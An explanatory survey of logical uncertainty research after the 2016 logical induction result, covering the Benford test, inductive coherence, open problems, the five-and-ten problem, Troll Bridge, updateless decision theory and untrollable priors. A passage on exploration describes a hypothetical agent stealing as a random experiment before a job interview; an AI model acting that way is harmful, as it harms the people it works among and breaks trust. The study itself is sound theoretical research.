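# Logical uncertainty research after the 2016 logical induction result

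## What is logical uncertainty, and why was it an alignment problem in 2014?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about claims whose truth already follows from what a person knows, but which the person has not worked out. The usual example is a distant digit of pi, such as the 10^100th decimal digit. The definition of pi determines this digit, but nobody has the computing power to find it. A sensible person who has to bet on it will put about 10% on each of the ten possible values. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, adds that people do this although no one has proved that the digits of pi are evenly spread in the long run.

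Mathematicians hold beliefs of this sort all the time. For example, they give a large number N a chance of about 1/ln N of being prime before anyone has checked it for divisors, although N either is prime or is not. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) recall that they felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, but they had no theory for working out by how much.

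A computer with one input wire and one output wire illustrates how logical uncertainty differs from ordinary uncertainty. Someone who knows exactly which program the computer runs may still be unsure of the output because the input was set by a coin toss she didn't see. Garrabrant and colleagues call this empirical uncertainty, and she can resolve it only by looking at the coin. She may also know the input but be unsure of the output because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd, and she hasn't worked that out. This is logical uncertainty, which she can resolve by thinking alone. Most practical problems involve both kinds.

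### Why probability theory leaves only 0 or 1

Probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. The reason is easier to see if we write the claims in a formal language, where a claim is called a sentence. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and its language can express claims like "this program, given 7, outputs 0". If the program halts with output 0, the claim has a proof in Peano arithmetic, because a step-by-step record of the run is one.

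The rules of probability assume logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. For example, let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". If φ is true, then it is a theorem, and so is "1 + 1 = 2 implies φ". Since P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B, a reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of φ. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives φ probability 0. Assigning φ a probability of 10% breaks the rules in either case.

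Probabilities that respect every logical relation among the sentences are called coherent. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) defines them with only two conditions. Every theorem has probability 1, and if the axioms rule out φ and ψ both being true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ). The person who assigns 10% to each value of the digit satisfies the second condition among her ten claims but violates the first, because one of the ten is a theorem and she does not know which.

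A small loophole is to write down a distribution with variables labelled "φ" and "not φ" and leave them unrelated. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) conceded this to a reviewer who had caught him overstating the point, but answered that such labels are only names and that the distribution doesn't help in reasoning about logic (Soares, 2016). So the problem is to weaken coherence without abandoning it.

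Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave the classical defence of coherence, which is based on betting. They treated a probability of 10% as a willingness to buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money for the person who accepts them, whatever turns out to be true, and a reasoner with coherent probabilities never accepts one. The person with 10% on every value can accept one. If the digit is in fact a 4 and a bookmaker sells her a ticket on 7, she loses her 10 cents in every possible world, since arithmetic is the same in all of them. But to pick that ticket on purpose, the bookmaker has to know that the digit is not a 7, and for a far enough digit nobody can do the computation. Yuan thinks immunity from every Dutch book is far too much to ask of a reasoner who is not omniscient. The 2016 result came from requiring immunity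 only against bookmakers with limited computing power.

The 10% answer is right in the sense that it is calibrated, meaning that of the claims a person gives probability p, a fraction p turn out true. Someone who gives 10% to "this digit is a 7" for each of a thousand far digits should expect about a hundred of them to be 7s. Calibration alone is a weak test, but it distinguishes her from a person who is sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit is a 9.

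### The place of the problem in MIRI's agenda

MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies how to keep AI systems that are more capable than people from doing harm. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out its research agenda. One part of the agenda, "highly reliable agent designs", covers four topics: logical uncertainty, realistic world-models (how an agent learns about a world that contains the agent), decision theory (what makes an action the best one available) and Vingean reflection (how an agent can reason about a successor smarter than itself). Soares and Fallenstein chose topics that few others were working on and on which they thought work could start at once. They also wanted work that would help with alignment in particular and that people could not safely hand over to an AI system.

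Soares and Fallenstein's example is a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly complicated contraption that takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. A reasoner may know every gear of the machine and still not know which chute the ball will leave by. They held that almost everything a smarter-than-human system thinks about is like this. It will have to judge the consequences of a plan, or the effect of running some software, without being able to follow every step in advance.

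Neighbouring research topics also depended on logical uncertainty. An agent inside the world it models cannot compute that world in full, because the computation would have to include the agent. An agent that builds a smarter successor cannot check in advance what the successor will do in every case, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. A related problem arises in decision theory when a deterministic program plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. To choose well, the program has to consider what follows if it cooperates and what follows if it defects, but it has only one output, so one of these options is logically impossible. A claim about what would follow from the impossible option is a logical counterfactual, and Soares later called a theory of logical uncertainty a likely prerequisite for handling such claims.

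Soares and Fallenstein used the history of chess to explain why they wanted a theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty, and not just systems that do it well. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution that searched a tree of possible moves with backtracking. No computer could run it to the end, but it showed what practical chess programs approximate, and so why one might trust their shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar account of reasoning in general, because they thought that testing plus a gut feeling would not be enough for systems more capable than their makers.

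It is hard to dispute that capable systems will reason about computations they have not run. The argument that this requires a theory depends on a judgement about how far testing can go, and on the hope that a theory of ideal reasoning would help us understand real systems. In January 2015 the same two researchers published a separate report on the topic, *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*. They acknowledged in its abstract, which MIRI printed in *New report*, that "no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty yet exists."

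An obvious objection is that practical AI systems are not theorem provers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation then considering a grant to MIRI, had asked reviewers to assess MIRI's papers. One of them argued that agents will reason by heuristics and use logic when it is useful, so puzzles about formal proof will not be a problem for them. Soares replied that the systems MIRI had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do. He said MIRI used logic because it is the main mathematical tool for writing down claims like "this program outputs 7", and that MIRI would gladly use a better one. He also argued that heuristics approximate something, and that if that thing would not work, the heuristics probably will not work well either.

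In the same document, he conceded that a principled probabilistic reasoner would probably escape the obstacles that Gödel's theorems pose for proof-based systems, and that he did not expect people to understand their early advanced systems well by default. He guessed that the real disagreement was about how hard such systems are to align without that understanding, and whether basic research can change what kind of system comes first. I think his reply is fair as a defence of using logic as a test bed.

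 That anything proved there would carry over to working systems was an expectation of his, and he had no example of it to offer.

### Attempts before 2015

The statistician I. J. Good had seen the difficulty by 1950, and philosophers then tried to loosen the rule that causes it. Ian Hacking (1967) let a reasoner set P(A) above P(B) until it has proved that A implies B. Under this proposal, someone who has not computed the digit does nothing wrong by saying 10%, or by saying 95%. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues criticize such proposals for leaving open what the probabilities should be before the proof arrives.

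Daniel Garber (1983) came to the question through the problem of old evidence in the philosophy of science. Suppose scientists have long been certain of some fact e, so that P(e) = 1, and a new theory T turns out to entail it. Bayes' theorem gives P(T | e) = P(e | T) × P(T) / P(e) = P(T), so e does not raise the probability of T, yet scientists do become more confident in T when they discover the entailment. Garber answered that they have learned a new logical fact, that T entails e, and that this fact can have its own probability.

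The philosopher David Corfield gives an example in a comment under Yuan's post. Suppose you have derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its top cut off, and you are 50% sure it is right. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. If the chance that the formula is wrong and still passes this check is 10%, your confidence should rise to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%. The calculation is easy given the 50% and the 10%, but Garber's approach does not provide those numbers. It also still requires the reasoner to know every truth of propositional logic.

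Logicians had meanwhile studied coherent probabilities over whole formal languages. Haim Gaifman (1964) showed that each coherent assignment amounts to a weighted mixture of complete, consistent theories, each of which settles every sentence as true or false without contradicting the axioms. Kurt Gödel had proved that Peano arithmetic leaves some sentences undecided. A coherent reasoner can assign intermediate probabilities to those sentences, but it must already be certain of anything that a computation can settle. Gaifman's result therefore describes a reasoner that has worked out every consequence of its axioms, and no program can compute its beliefs.

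Abram Demski (2012) asked for a program that approaches such beliefs over time. His prior is based on a random process that builds a theory. The process draws sentences endlessly, with simpler ones more likely, and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. The probability of φ is the chance that φ ends up in the finished theory. No program can check consistency with certainty, but a program can improve its estimates by searching for contradictions through longer and longer proofs.

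Soares points out that Demski's prior gives zero probability to all of Peano arithmetic's induction axioms being true together, because there are infinitely many of them and the prior treats them independently. MIRI focused on a different weakness, which was timing. A program can approach coherent beliefs in the limit and still give any probability to a claim about a computation until it finds a proof. It might be 100% sure that another program outputs 0 and also 100% sure that it outputs 1 until it runs that program, which makes its estimates useless as a substitute for running it.

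In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012; journal version 2013), Marcus Hutter and his co-authors turned a list of desirable properties for a prior over sentences into technical requirements, and proved that a prior can meet all of them. Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no program can even approximate the prior Hutter's group had defined, which ruled it out for MIRI's purposes.

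Paul Christiano's 2014 report for MIRI, *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*, covered topics from the definition of coherent belief to possible algorithms. Soares and Fallenstein took from this line of work the idea that a limited reasoner can entertain any assignment of true and false that looks consistent so far, and drop it as soon as it finds a contradiction. They did not think Christiano's prior or Demski's was fully satisfactory. Part of the problem, they wrote, was that nobody yet knew which properties a good prior should have, or could have.

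### Two goals and two algorithms

Researchers had no agreed test for a solution, so they listed properties that a good reasoner should have and looked for algorithms with those properties. By the spring of 2016, MIRI had narrowed the list to two, which *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes. First, a good reasoner should notice logical relations between claims before it can settle the claims themselves. For example, if a program cannot output both an odd and an even number, the reasoner's probabilities for the two outcomes should add up to at most 1. Second, it should notice how often claims of a certain kind are true, so it should assign a 10% probability to a distant digit of pi being a 7.

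Inductive coherence makes the goal about relations precise. Take a program M that at each stage n gives every sentence φ a probability M_n(φ). Call a sequence of sentences quickly computable if some program can write down the nth one in time polynomial in n. (Writing a claim down can be quick even when deciding it is hopeless.) M is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

- The probability of a plain contradiction goes to 0.
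- If φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on are quickly computable and each provably implies the next, then M_n(φ_n) settles down to a limit.
- If φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n are quickly computable and, for every n, exactly one of the three is provably the true one, then M_n(φ_n) + M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(χ_n) goes to 1.

The condition on sums is the most important. If the first place holds a sequence of theorems and each of the other two holds a contradiction, the probabilities of the contradictions go to 0, so M_n(φ_n) must go to 1. For large n, the program therefore assigns the nth theorem a probability near 1 by stage n, even if the lengths of the shortest proofs grow faster than exponentially. Demski's requirement allowed the program to withhold high probability from each theorem until that theorem was proved.

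Garrabrant and colleagues met the definition in *Inductive Coherence* by altering Demski's prior to draw random programs instead of random sentences. They treated everything a program prints as a batch of claims to accept or reject together. A short program that prints only theorems will almost surely be drawn eventually, and it never contradicts the axioms. Programs that contradict it are rejected once the search for contradictions has gone far enough. The method takes an enormous amount of computation, since stage n draws 2^n programs and runs the proof search to the same length. They also had no reason to expect that their algorithm would ever settle on 10% for the far digit of pi.

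Garrabrant had already addressed that side of the problem with the Benford test. Benford's law gives the frequency of first digits in many natural collections of numbers, and it predicts that a number starts with a 1 with probability log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%. The powers of 3 provably follow it. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) uses a very fast-growing sequence of powers of 3. It starts with 3^3 = 27, then 3^27, which is about 7.6 trillion, then an exponential tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s. Probably nobody will ever know the first digit of that third number. An algorithm passes the test if its probability for "the nth number starts with a 1" approaches log₁₀ 2 as n grows, while its running time stays within a set bound.

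A program can pass the test simply by having 0.301 written into it. The general version prevents this by requiring the right frequency p on every sequence of decidable claims that looks like the record of a biased coin. To define this exactly, let W be a program k bits long that quickly selects some of the claims, and let r be the share of provable claims among the first m it selects. The sequence qualifies if there is a constant c such that, for every such program, the gap between r and p stays below c × k × √(log log m) / √m. A real coin's record stays within such a bound almost surely. If no quick program can find a subset with a different frequency, p is the best available probability for each claim.

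The algorithm that passes uses reference classes. For the Nth sentence, it tries the probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1. It tests each candidate against short programs that act as critics, each of which selects a family of sentences containing the Nth. For each critic, the algorithm looks for a simple reference class that overlaps with the critic's family. Among the settled sentences in the overlap, the share that are true should be close to the candidate. The algorithm returns the candidate that holds up best against its most damaging critic. The result is a learned base rate, and the search also determines which claims count as similar. However, the general theorem covers the towers of 3s only if their first digits look random to every quick program, which is a conjecture.

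A second paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, treated the frequency problem as prediction with late feedback. The predictor observes the results of small computations and has to forecast those of large ones, which may arrive after any delay. Standard methods that weight forecasters by their past success can fail badly here, because a forecaster may make many bets that all depend on one unseen outcome and do very well or very badly by luck. The paper instead scored forecasters on sparse subsequences of their predictions, chosen so that the outcomes are independent. Soares thought neither this paper nor *Inductive Coherence* very compelling alone, but he was interested that the obvious brute-force method for each goal seemed to interfere with the other goal.

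### Why both at once was hard

The random-theory construction bases a sentence's probability on the lengths of programs that output it, without tracking how often similar claims have turned out to be true. The Benford algorithm does track this, but only for claims that are eventually settled. It has no such record for sentences that the axioms leave undecided, and Garrabrant and colleagues could not tell whether its probabilities for those sentences converge. They ended the Benford paper by asking whether some program could pass the general test and also converge to coherent probabilities.

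The two demands do not conflict in principle, because the frequency test concerns sentences that can be proved or disproved, while the freedom in a coherent limit concerns undecidable sentences. *Asymptotic logical uncertainty connection to random logical extensions* explains that using a separate method for each kind fails because there is no way to determine which sentences are which. A single method would have to satisfy both demands without distinguishing between the two kinds.

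Garrabrant had been working towards such a method for over two years, at first as an outsider. In December 2013, at a Los Angeles meetup for readers of LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this work first appeared, he described his proposal for a random theory to Demski, who was almost the only other person working on the same problem. They started a study group in April 2014 and later dropped the proposal, because under it, learning that A implies B could sharply lower the probability of B. A conversation at MIRI that August, about assigning probability 1/10 to each possible value of a late digit of pi, led Garrabrant to set his group the Benford test. They failed at it for about six months. In March 2015 he found an algorithm, which he considered ugly. That July he defined inductive coherence as a stepping stone towards doing both jobs at once, and a couple of months later Benya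 Fallenstein showed that a modified form of Demski's prior achieved it.

The missing idea came to Garrabrant in February 2016, while he was walking to work. He noticed that a reasoner that fails the Benford test, or fails to be coherent in the limit, can be made to lose money. It loses to a gambler who starts with finite wealth, sees the reasoner's probabilities each day and bets at those odds whenever he likes. One kind of gambler can make unlimited money if the reasoner gets frequencies wrong, and another kind can if its beliefs never become coherent. A reasoner from whom no such gambler can make unlimited money would therefore have both properties. Taylor pointed out that they could consider only gamblers whose bets vary continuously with the odds, and the same day she and Garrabrant proved that there are probabilities no gambler of this kind can beat. MIRI's researchers spent the next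 six months refining the theory, and for much of that time they were not sure they wanted to publish it.

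## What did logical induction leave unsolved?

Garrabrant and colleagues closed *Logical Induction* with four open problems. The paper describes a reasoner that gives probabilities to sentences day by day, while a procedure called a deductive process outputs more and more proved sentences. The gamblers are traders, programs that buy and sell shares in sentences at the reasoner's current probabilities, and a share is worth $1 if its sentence is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unbounded profits while risking only a bounded amount. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this criterion. They also prove that a logical inductor's probabilities become coherent in the limit and that it learns base rates, such as 10% for a distant digit of pi. But the criterion does not solve the four problems.

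One unsolved problem is how to direct the reasoner's effort toward a particular question. Someone curious about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, would want the reasoner to work on sentences that bear on it. The criterion does not require this, because it applies to all sentences together over unlimited time and does not limit the probability assigned to any one sentence on any given day. The 2016 algorithm has no way to direct its effort either. Garrabrant and colleagues imagined a second program that would consult a partly trained logical inductor about which facts are related and decide when to train it further, but they called the idea purely speculative.

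Logical induction also leaves efficiency unsolved, for a similar reason. The criterion limits the traders' computing time but not the reasoner's, and a reasoner that no polynomial-time trader can exploit has to run longer than any of them. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the runtime as "abysmal". They proposed an experiment with a narrow domain, a collection of very fast traders, and standard approximation methods for finding prices at which the traders together have almost nothing to gain. They wrote that it was still to be tested whether such a system would learn to respect logical patterns.

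"Logical Induction" also returns to the problem of old evidence, which Garber had tried to solve in 1983. Its example is the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers knew about long before Einstein's theory explained it. A logical inductor gets better at finding patterns in data it has already seen, but it finds them by running through every polynomial-time strategy, which explains little about how a scientist invents a theory.

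The last problem is logical counterfactuals, which the paper calls counterpossibilities. In 1993 a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curves would not be modular. The 1994 proof showed that this assumption contradicts the axioms, and anything follows from a contradiction, including 1 = 2. The 1993 answer seems more sensible. A logical inductor probably gives similar answers before the theorem is proved, because it must still account for the possibility that the theorem is false, but no theorem guarantees this. A bet on what follows from a claim is void once the deductive process refutes the claim, so traders cannot profit by correcting an unreasonable answer.

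### No deadline for good beliefs

The theorems about logical inductors describe the limit, or what happens after some unspecified day, so they require little of any finite period. For example, they would still hold if a logical inductor's probabilities were overwritten for the first 10^100 days. On each day n of that period, the altered reasoner could give 99% to "the nth digit of pi is a 9" and 1% to the negation, as long as it went back to the original probabilities from day 10^100 + 1.

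A trader who buys one share of the negation every day pays 1 cent for something that is worth $1 about nine times in ten, and so gains about 89 cents a day. The total gain is finite, roughly 0.89 × 10^100 dollars, because the mispricing stops after N days. If some other trader could exploit the altered reasoner after day N, then a copy of that trader with the N days of strange prices written into its program could exploit the original reasoner, which no trader can do. The altered reasoner therefore still meets the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the general result, called "closure under finite perturbations", in an appendix.

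The example relies on added nonsense that MIRI's algorithm doesn't contain, so it is an objection to the criterion and not directly to the algorithm. But Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's convergence bounds uncomputable, so no general procedure can calculate a day after which its errors on a given pattern stay below, say, 1%.

Garrabrant and colleagues reply that logical induction should be compared with Solomonoff induction, Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of ideal prediction. Solomonoff's predictor considers every computable hypothesis about its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates by Bayes' theorem. Nobody can run it, but its basic scheme of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that their traders would supply a similar scheme for uncertainty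 about logic. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) also defends idealised models. In it, a programmer complains that nobody could run a theorist's model, and the theorist answers that the model is meant to help people understand something that will also matter in programs they do run. The paper cautions that sometimes the feature that makes a model intractable also makes it too unlike the thing it should explain.

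The comparison with Solomonoff is also less favourable than it looks, because Bayesian mixtures like his have a guarantee that holds at every finite time. If an expert starts with weight w, the predictor's total extra loss compared with that expert never exceeds log(1/w). An expert with a starting weight of 1/1,024 can therefore beat the predictor by at most 10 bits, however long they run. The logical induction criterion requires each trader's profit to be finite but doesn't specify a bound, which is why the reasoner with 10^100 bad days satisfies it.

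### One deductive process or all of them

A second complaint is that the definition refers to a single deductive process. Suppose a reasoner adopts a logical inductor's limiting probabilities on day 1 and never changes them. It is right about every theorem from the start, yet it fails the criterion. The definition counts the value of a trader's shares in every world that the deductive process has not yet ruled out, so a trader can build up unlimited profits on paper from unlikely bets that never pay off.

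This unchanging reasoner passes a weaker form of the criterion, which has to hold for only one deductive process. But a programmer who knows what that process will prove can write the answers into the program in advance, so the reasoner can pass without learning anything.

This led to the argument that the 2016 paper should have emphasized a universal criterion, which requires one algorithm to succeed with any deductive process. MIRI's algorithm already qualifies, since its construction works for any deductive process. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat, who worked on these problems with MIRI's researchers, completed most of a proof that the weak and original criteria admit the same algorithms under this requirement. The public account of this result comes from memory and may omit technical assumptions. The universal version excludes the trivial cases but still sets no deadlines, so an algorithm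 can output nonsense for the first N days with any deductive process and still qualify.

### The five-and-ten problem

A logical inductor has beliefs but does not act on them. An obvious way to build an agent from one is to calculate the expected payoff of each action, given that the agent takes it, and choose the action with the highest. The five-and-ten problem shows how this can fail. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money, so it should take the $10. But the agent is a program that can reason about its own code. If it becomes certain that it will take the $5, then P(take 10) = 0, and the probability of any result given that it takes the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined.

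Demski and Garrabrant describe a worse problem for an agent that relies on proofs. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. No such statement looks true. One such statement, S, is "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". If S has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the 5, which makes the first half of S true. The second half is also true, because logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the agent's own axioms are strong enough to show this.

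Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S. A proof of S therefore exists, and an agent with enough time finds it and takes $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because of a claim that is true only because the agent rejects the $10. More time to think does not help, because the agent found the proof by thinking.

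*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that the five-and-ten problem persists for logical inductors, even though they need not be certain of their own actions. In this version, there is one agent for each n, and each chooses between 5 and 10. The nth agent takes the 5 if its conditional expectation of utility is higher for the 5, and the 10 otherwise. Utility is a tenth of the amount taken, so the true values are 0.5 and 1. For some logical inductors, the agents never settle on taking the 10.

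The cause is a trader that bets that taking the 10 would be worthless. Suppose the logical inductor assigns probability one in a million to "the agent takes the 10", and one in ten million to "the agent takes the 10 and gets utility 1". The expected utility of the 10, given that the agent takes it, is then 0.1, which is below the 0.5 from taking the 5. So the agent takes the 5. The bet applied only if the agent took the 10, so it is void and the trader loses nothing. The trader can then make the same bet about each later agent.

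A standard remedy is epsilon-exploration, which forces the agent to take a random action in a small share of rounds. The trader's bets then count in some rounds, so the trader loses money. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore, or it can treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the others. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate why uncertainty alone is not enough with an agent that always goes left because it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other things would go wrong. Its expectations about going right are well defined but useless for deciding whether to do so.

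An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration, because doing something unpredictably can have different consequences from doing it as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a random experiment, it may go unpunished, because the interviewer cannot predict the theft or does not think a single anomaly deserves punishment. If the agent then concludes that stealing is worthwhile and adopts it as a policy, it will not get the job.

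Demski and Garrabrant study the problem because they think it exposes a confusion about what the consequences of an action are for an agent that is part of the world it models, not because they fear that future machines will pass up available gains. Soares and Fallenstein had given the same reason for studying logical counterfactuals, and they examined two attempts to build a decision theory on them, one using graphical models and one using proof search. Bounded inductive rationality, a later theory, takes a different approach to choice.

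### Troll Bridge

One way to block spurious proofs is the "chicken rule", under which an agent immediately takes any action to which it assigns probability 0. Such an agent cannot be certain in advance that it will avoid an action unless its logic is inconsistent. In *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski presents a problem by Eisenstat in which the chicken rule itself causes trouble.

A troll guards a bridge. A safe crossing is worth 10 to the agent, the alternative path through a stream is worth 0, and an explosion on the bridge is worth −10. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which here means that it crosses because of the chicken rule. The agent is certain of whatever it can prove, and apart from the chicken rule it takes the action with the higher expected value. Since it cannot prove that its own logic is consistent, it cannot be sure the bridge is safe,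 but it ought to be able to treat the crossing as a gamble with good odds. Instead, it can prove the following:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream, so it did not cross because crossing looked better. It crossed because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.
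4. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

The agent never crosses. The argument doesn't depend on the odds or the size of the loss, so the agent would refuse even if it stood to lose only 0.000001 in the explosion. If the agent explores at random, the troll can treat exploration as a dumb reason too, and a similar proof works. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each trip, before it finds the argument and stops crossing.

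A commenter under the post found the agent's reasoning sane. The agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea, which would mean proving its own logic consistent, and a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Demski agreed that the reasoning is not obviously pathological, but he compared it with chess. A player who judges a move by assuming "I must have gone mad if I play this" will avoid good moves only because they look mad, so she has to work out the move's consequences first. Demski did not think such cases were common, and trolls of this kind were not high on his list of concerns. He uses the problem to test theories of counterfactuals. It also counts against the chicken rule, but without that rule the much more common spurious proofs return.

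*My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a later post, describes two easy ways across the bridge. One is to let the agent's beliefs depart from what it has proved. The other is to use a decision theory with its own account of what each action would cause, rather than one that treats the action as evidence. But for an agent that reasons about its own program, the second way requires a theory of logical counterfactuals, which nobody has.

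### Decisions from before the proof

Garrabrant's other obstacle is that an agent sometimes does better by ignoring something it has learned. Demski and Garrabrant explain the idea with a card game. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing, so she is tempted to do it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time.

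Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, handles this by telling an agent to do what its earlier self would have committed to. It is easy to say what the earlier self believed about a card, but harder when the unknown is a mathematical fact. In counterlogical mugging, a reliable predictor computes a distant digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for, say, $100. If it is odd, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid in the even case. Before anyone has computed the digit, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. An agent that already knows the digit is even would only lose $100 by paying.

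To be updateless here, the agent would have to consult the logical inductor as it was on some earlier day. That day must come before the inductor has worked out the digit, but if it is too early, the inductor's probabilities may be worthless, since nothing guarantees good beliefs by any particular time. Demski and Garrabrant add that the earlier self has to foresee every situation the agent may meet, whereas a realistic agent keeps thinking of new possibilities. The earlier self, though less capable, must also search through whole policies. With 20 possible observations and 2 actions, there are 2^20 of these, or about a million.

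*UDT1.01*, from a later series of posts, explores a partial remedy in which the earlier self passes on an algorithm for answering questions instead of a fixed table of beliefs. The later self can then ask the algorithm complicated questions, within a time limit that grows with the question. Choosing this limit raises the same problem as choosing which day's beliefs to use, because an earlier self with enough time will compute the digit.

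### Choosing which theorems to show

A logical inductor does not apply Bayes' theorem when it learns a new proof. Demski wanted to keep Bayesian updating because an agent that revises its mathematical beliefs in any other way would, judging by its current beliefs, prefer to rewrite itself. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, he showed that a Bayesian agent of this kind can be manipulated by someone who shows it only true theorems.

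The simplest version of the proof is mainly Garrabrant's. Let P be a computable probability assignment that respects propositional logic and gives no theorem probability 0, and let x be a sentence with a probability between 0 and 1. Then some theorem t has P(t | x) at most 1/2. Otherwise, a program could separate the provable sentences from the disprovable ones by checking whether their probability given x is above 1/2. Logicians have proved that no program can do this.

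The troll now shows the Bayesian a proof of "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is. Learning it rules out the cases where x is true and t is false. Those cases make up at least half of the probability of x, and the probability of "not x" is untouched, so the odds of x fall by at least half. If x starts at 50%, one such theorem brings it down to 33% or less, and ten of them, each with a new t, bring it below 0.1%. The troll can then do the same to "not x" to push x back up, and can repeat this as often as it likes. Demski compares the effect to that of the Banach–Tarski paradox, a strange consequence of the axiom of choice that may make people doubt the axiom.

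A follow-up post, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, sketches an argument that such manipulation is fairly easy, because a troll with little computing power can use theorems that shift the odds by less than half. Demski was more worried that a Bayesian mathematician could mislead itself in the same way by searching for proofs in an unlucky order, and be badly wrong about sentences that it later proves or refutes.

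Eisenstat found a solution, which Demski published in January 2018 as *An Untrollable Mathematician*. It uses Demski's 2012 prior with a simpler consistency check. Sentences are drawn at random from a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability, and each need only be consistent with the earlier ones by propositional logic. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the resulting sequence as the order in which nature reveals truths. When the Bayesian sees a proof of s, it updates on "s is the next sentence that nature revealed" rather than on "s is true".

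This blocks the troll because, however many implications the troll has shown, the chance that x itself comes next is at least μ(x). So while x is undecided, its probability stays between μ(x) and 1 − μ(not x). Eisenstat also proved that the probabilities converge as proofs come in, and that the limit depends only on which sentences the Bayesian eventually sees, not on their order. If it eventually sees every logical truth, the limit is coherent.

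The protection is weak for most sentences. The values of μ add up to 1, so fewer than 1,000 sentences can have a μ above 0.001. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's cartoon version of the result, pointed out that a troll may still swing the probabilities of nearly all the others between 0.001 and 0.999. The prior also assumes that each new truth comes from the same fixed distribution, so it never learns that someone is selecting the proofs, even after a long run of proofs that all point the same way. It is also not known to learn base rates, such as 10% for a distant digit of pi. Logical inductors do learn them, and they also resist trolls, since a trader could profit by buying x each time its price fell and selling when it rose. Demski still called logical induction "the gold standard for logical uncertainty", though it is not exactly Bayesian.

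### How "Embedded Agency" restated the questions

In *Embedded Agency*, whose *Decision Theory* part first appeared online in October 2018, Demski and Garrabrant traced these difficulties to a common source. Standard theories of rational choice describe an agent like their character Alexei, who plays a video game. He is separate from the game's world, can hold all of it in his head, and never has to think about himself. Their other character, Emmy, is part of the world she acts on and smaller than it, and her own future actions are among the facts about it.

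Demski and Garrabrant place logical uncertainty under the question of how an agent like Emmy can model a world too big for her, and five-and-ten, logical counterfactuals and updatelessness under the question of how she can choose at all. They argue that logical uncertainty affects ordinary science as well. To do a Bayesian test of a hypothesis, Emmy has to know how probable it makes each observation. If she can't work out what the hypothesis implies, she doesn't know how much credit to give it when an observation comes in. They call logical induction "an early attempt" at an answer.

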